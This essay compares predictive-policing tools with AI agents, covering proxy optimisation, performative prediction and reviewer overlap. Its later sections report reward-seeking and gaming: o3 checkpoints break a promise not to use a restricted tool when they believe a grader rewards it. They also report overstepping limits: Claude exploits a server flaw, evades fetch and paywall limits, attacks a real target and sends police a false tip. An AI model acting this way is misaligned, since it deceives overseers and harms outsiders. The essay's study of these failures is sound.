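A face search program only ranks photographs, and an officer has to decide whether to make an arrest. AI companies now sell agents, which browse the web, run code and fill in forms, often with nobody reading each step. A lesson from policing tools applies to these agents only if they share the feature that led to it. Most machine learning systems share some of these features, such as training on a stand-in for the real goal. Other features came from the policing tools' limited abilities, since they could only produce a map, a score or a list.

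### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Like every tool described so far, the most capable language models use a proxy for their purpose. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a chatbot, so they train it to score well with a *grader*, a person or program that rates its answers. The gap between proxy and purpose therefore carries over, but it is less obvious how much more harm it does as systems get better at raising their scores.

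*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works this out for a simple model. A person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of these features, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

Suppose a police force has ten officers to divide between preventing burglaries and supervising street stops. With nobody on either job, the city would have 100 burglaries and 100 wrongful stops a month. Each officer on burglary halves the burglaries, and each officer on supervision halves the wrongful stops. Residents mind a wrongful stop as much as a burglary, but the software that assigns the officers counts only burglaries. It starts with three officers on burglary and keeps moving more there from supervision.

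| Officers on burglary | Officers supervising stops | Burglaries | Wrongful stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 50.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 |

The first moves cut the total by half. Further moves raise it, although burglaries keep falling. Moving the last officer prevents a tenth of a burglary a month and causes 50 more wrongful stops. A chief who saw only the burglary figures would think the software was improving in every row of the table.

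Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's changes settle down, every feature missing from its goal ends up at the lowest level it can reach. In the example, that is zero officers on supervision. They also proved when this must leave the person worse off. Let *s* list the levels of all the features, let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that the available resources allow *s*, and let *U*(*s*) be its value to the person. The main condition concerns this set:

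$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

For every *u*, the set of feasible states of the world worth at least *u* must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in the table, are one way to satisfy this condition. The other requirement is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Supervision cannot fall below zero officers, so wrongful stops cannot rise above about 100. If the software could also cancel the training and rules that maintain this limit, and each cancellation doubled wrongful stops, the harm would have no limit.

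The theorem covers the eventual outcome but not its timing, and a system that stops early may do a lot of good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled a website that recommends content, where the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the goal included only the first two, total value rose for a while and then fell steeply. Whichever pair of features they chose, the eventual result was a loss.

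The policing tools did not optimise in this sense. PredPol forecast where people would report crimes, but it did not try out different patrols to find which lowered the figures. Only people, such as the Pasco County deputies whose managers counted their visits, tried hard to improve a measured figure. The policing cases are therefore good evidence that proxies can be badly wrong, but weak evidence about what a strong optimiser does with a wrong proxy.

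Language models provide better evidence, because many developers train them with *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs that earn a higher score more likely. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained against an imperfect reward and checked the results using the better measure that the reward was meant to imitate. As optimisation increased, the score on the better measure rose and then fell, much as in the table.

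Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every omitted feature as it was, so that gains on the goal are real gains. This is hard without a list of what the goal omits. The other is to let the person revise the goal as the world changes. This is guaranteed to help only if the goal always includes the features that matter most at the time, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly relative to how fast the person reacts. If the robot may waste resources freely, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

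The second remedy also works only if the person notices changes in features that the goal omits. Police forces had years to revise how they used PredPol, but most kept no record of how many people officers stopped in its boxes. A company running fast AI agents could lack such measurements and also have too little time to make revisions.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Patrols can add crimes to the records or prevent them, so the next forecast uses data that the last one helped to produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*, with crime forecasting among their examples. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcomes it predicts. For instance, when a bank charges borrowers a higher interest rate because it predicts they are likely to default, the higher rate makes them more likely to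 default.

The usual response is to retrain the model on new data whenever its forecasts drift. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process settles. They call a model *stable* if retraining it on the data it has produced gives back the same model. Retraining is certain to reach a single stable model if:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes slightly. γ measures how strongly the model's error curves upwards as its settings move away from the best ones. β limits how abruptly the slope of that error can change as the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero, so the model settles as long as the data do not shift too much in response to it.

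A stable model can still give a false picture. This example is adapted from the paper's example of a biased coin. Suppose that with equal patrols, police would record a crime on 60% of days in district A and 40% in district B. The forecasts affect the patrols, and the patrols affect the records. For every 10 points a forecast is above 50%, recorded crime rises by 2 points, and for every 10 points below, it falls by 2.

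A model trained on the first records forecasts that district A will have 60% of recorded crime. Police act on that forecast, and A's share of recorded crime rises to 62%. The retrained model forecasts 62%, which leads to a recorded share of 62.4%. The shares eventually settle at 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B, where the forecasts match the records exactly and retraining changes nothing. The model's own influence has widened the gap between the districts from 20 points to 25, but an auditor who compared forecasts with records would find no error.

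The model with the lowest error is even more misleading. If the developer searched for the forecasts with the lowest squared error on the records those forecasts produced, the result would be about 67% for A and 33% for B. These forecasts would be slightly wrong, because the records would come out at 63% and 37%. They would still have the lowest error because they make the two districts' records more different and so easier to predict.

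Ordinary retraining does not find that model because it treats the latest records as fixed. A system that tried different forecasts and kept whichever scored best over time could find it. This problem is more serious for capable AI than it was for PredPol, which only fitted a formula to past crimes.

If the world reacts too strongly to a model's forecasts, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, a forecast above a certain level makes the outcome vanish and a forecast below it brings the outcome back, so the model flips between two extremes forever. The same would happen if patrols prevented every crime on a block until the software moved them elsewhere. In the Oakland urn model, the patrols do settle, but they all end up in one area.

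*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails. One assumption is that the error has a single minimum and rises steeply enough away from it, which is generally untrue of large neural networks. Retraining such a network may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Capable AI may also change the standard by which people judge it. If people talk to a chatbot every day, their opinions may shift towards the ones it expresses, and developers then use those people's ratings to train the next version. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls this "performative target shift". Policing differs here, because a patrol doesn't change what counts as a burglary. The shift would also be harder to detect than a distorted crime map, because there is no equivalent of a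 victim survey to record what people would have preferred if they had never used the system.

### Reviewers who rely on the same signal

When police find a suspect through a facial recognition search, a witness who then picks that suspect out of a line-up adds little evidence, because the software already chose the face for its resemblance to the culprit. The same problem arises whenever a reviewer judges an output by the quality that the system selected for. It can be worse with language models, because training may select directly for the reviewer's approval.

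Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer notices 80 of the errors. The reviewer approves the other 920 answers, of which 20, or about 2%, are wrong. The developer then trains the model on the reviewer's verdicts. The model can get more approval by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice. Suppose it corrects 40 of the 80 errors and replaces the other 40 with errors the reviewer misses. The reviewer now approves all 1,000 answers, of which 60, or 6%, are wrong.

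The model now makes 60 errors instead of 100, but anyone who relies on the review is worse off, because 6% of approved answers are wrong instead of 2%. A second reviewer who checks answers the same way would approve the same wrong ones. Someone who ran the code or looked up the sources could still find the errors, just as phone records can clear a man whose face resembles the thief's.

An officer reviewing a police report drafted by AI has information that the software lacks. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that uses a language model to draft an officer's report from the camera's audio. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, and may remember a gesture or a weapon at the scene that the audio didn't capture. A supervisor who only read the draft couldn't add those details. The officer's advantage shrinks if they read the draft first and then remember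 events the way it describes them.

Ian Adams and colleagues tested drafting software of this kind in *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized American police department. The software did not significantly reduce the time officers spent on reports, although faster writing was its main selling point. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a new trial might find that they save time. But writing time is a risky proxy for report quality, because officers could also save time by skimming the draft. The trial did not establish whether the software made reports more or less accurate.

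Reviewers can also trust an algorithm too little. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) describes a child-welfare service that introduced a more accurate risk model. Staff then overrode the model's advice more often than was justified. The paper argues that even a perfectly fair algorithm may not make the whole system fair, so researchers should judge the people, rules and software together.

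### Whose aims count, and whether the system follows them

Osoba and colleagues used feedback loops in policing to make that case. Two papers from 2026 use the same example to argue that alignment is not something a system can have by itself.

LaCroix separates three sources of misalignment. The objective may be a bad proxy, people may not know enough about what the system is doing, or the people the system affects may want different things. He argues that in predictive policing these problems make each other worse. The bias in arrest records is hard to see from outside, and the neighbourhoods that suffer most have the least power to correct it. Fixing one source need not fix the others, since a perfectly accurate and transparent program could still serve the police at the expense of residents.

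LaCroix expects the problem to grow as AI systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has a precise target that few people dispute. He presents his view as a claim about structure, not a theorem. The policing cases fit it fairly well. Everyone in Virginia's courts could agree on what the risk score calculated, but the judges still disagreed about how to use it.

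*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that human values conflict and change, that nobody can guarantee a complex system's behaviour in every situation, and that well-aligned systems can still do harm together. The policing loop illustrates the last point, since each patrol might be reasonable on its own. The paper accepts that having AI follow principles chosen by a fair process is more plausible than giving it one fixed set of values, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

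A technical alignment researcher can accept most of this and still say it leaves out a separate problem. Developers have to be able to make an AI system follow anyone's instructions before it matters whose instructions it follows. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), which also discusses whose goals count, lists conveying a goal to the system as a separate step in delegating a task. An operator can fail at that step even when it knows exactly what it wants and nobody objects.

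Neither of the 2026 papers really denies this. LaCroix says his account complements technical research. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that some working definitions count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even if it hurts no one. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the word "misalignment" covers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses it broadly enough to include both biased algorithms and machines that resist being switched off.

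The policing cases are evidence almost entirely about whose aims count. The software worked as it was set up to. When police chiefs in Britain wanted more face matches, they lowered the threshold and got them. A program that followed orders more reliably would not have helped the families in Pasco County, because the sheriff's office gave the orders. But none of these cases can show how hard it is to make a far more capable system follow orders.

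### Models that respond to their graders

PredPol had no information about its inspectors and no way to use any, so it could not adjust its map to what the Los Angeles inspector general would think of it. The same is true of COMPAS, VioGén and the Pasco points table. In policing, only people worked out what their superiors rewarded and changed their behaviour to match.

Some language models now do something similar. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

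A model whose goal is to help users behaves the same as one whose goal is to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company style guides, set in a world where the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the copies would hold opposite beliefs. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader ahead of users.

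The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences, because when the researchers changed models' beliefs about only one party, the models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also chose matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option would make the code better.

Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints tended to favor the grader over users, and over OpenAI's leadership, more than earlier ones did. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

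The same method showed an effect on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish its task without the tool. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each copy broke the promise:

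| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had read about its grader. The difference between the two copies matters more than either rate alone, because the documents discussed honesty so much that they may have made both copies more honest.

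Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its tendency to follow the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

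These results concern coding tasks and intermediate versions of one model, before OpenAI had given it any safety training. They do not show how the released o3 behaved or how common reward-seeking is in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8. This evidence is weaker because a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

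Reward-seeking does not fit neatly into a dispute over whose aims count. OpenAI uses graders to represent what its developers and users want, and a model that follows the grader against the wishes of both serves nobody's aims. LaCroix's claim that AI systems have no inherent values because people program their objectives describes the Pasco points table well, but it fits the late checkpoint less well. That model broke promises when it believed a grader would approve, and nobody at OpenAI had to write an instruction telling it to.

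This also limits a method that worked well for the policing tools. An investigator could read the points table to see what it counted, then imagine a perfect version and ask what would still go wrong. With a trained model, reading the training goal is not enough, because the model can learn something other than what the goal rewards. In a well-known experiment that Højmark and colleagues mention, an AI player earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

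### Acting without an officer in between

None of the policing tools could do anything outside the computer until somebody used its output. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what can happen when that step is missing. The company collected cases in which its AI model Claude, during tests or work inside the company, did things on real websites that nobody had intended. They fall into four groups:

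1. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
2. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
3. It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
4. It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less serious than earlier incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

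This is a company's account of its own product, and it leaves out many details to protect the websites concerned. A collection of cases also cannot show how often such behaviour happens. These cases do not show that Claude was trying to please a grader, either. Højmark and colleagues tested this in o3 by changing its beliefs about graders and comparing the results, but Anthropic did not do the same with Claude. A model that had only learned to finish its task despite obstacles might have done the same things.

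The earlier incidents point towards that simpler explanation. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to end the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The models seem to have pursued a task too far and given too little weight to the damage to outsiders, rather than followed a hidden goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the same kind of failure, though a handful of incidents cannot confirm it.

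In one of the October cases, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the fields for a name and contact details blank. It sent this false signal directly to the police, whereas PredPol could add false signals to police records only through the officers who followed its maps.
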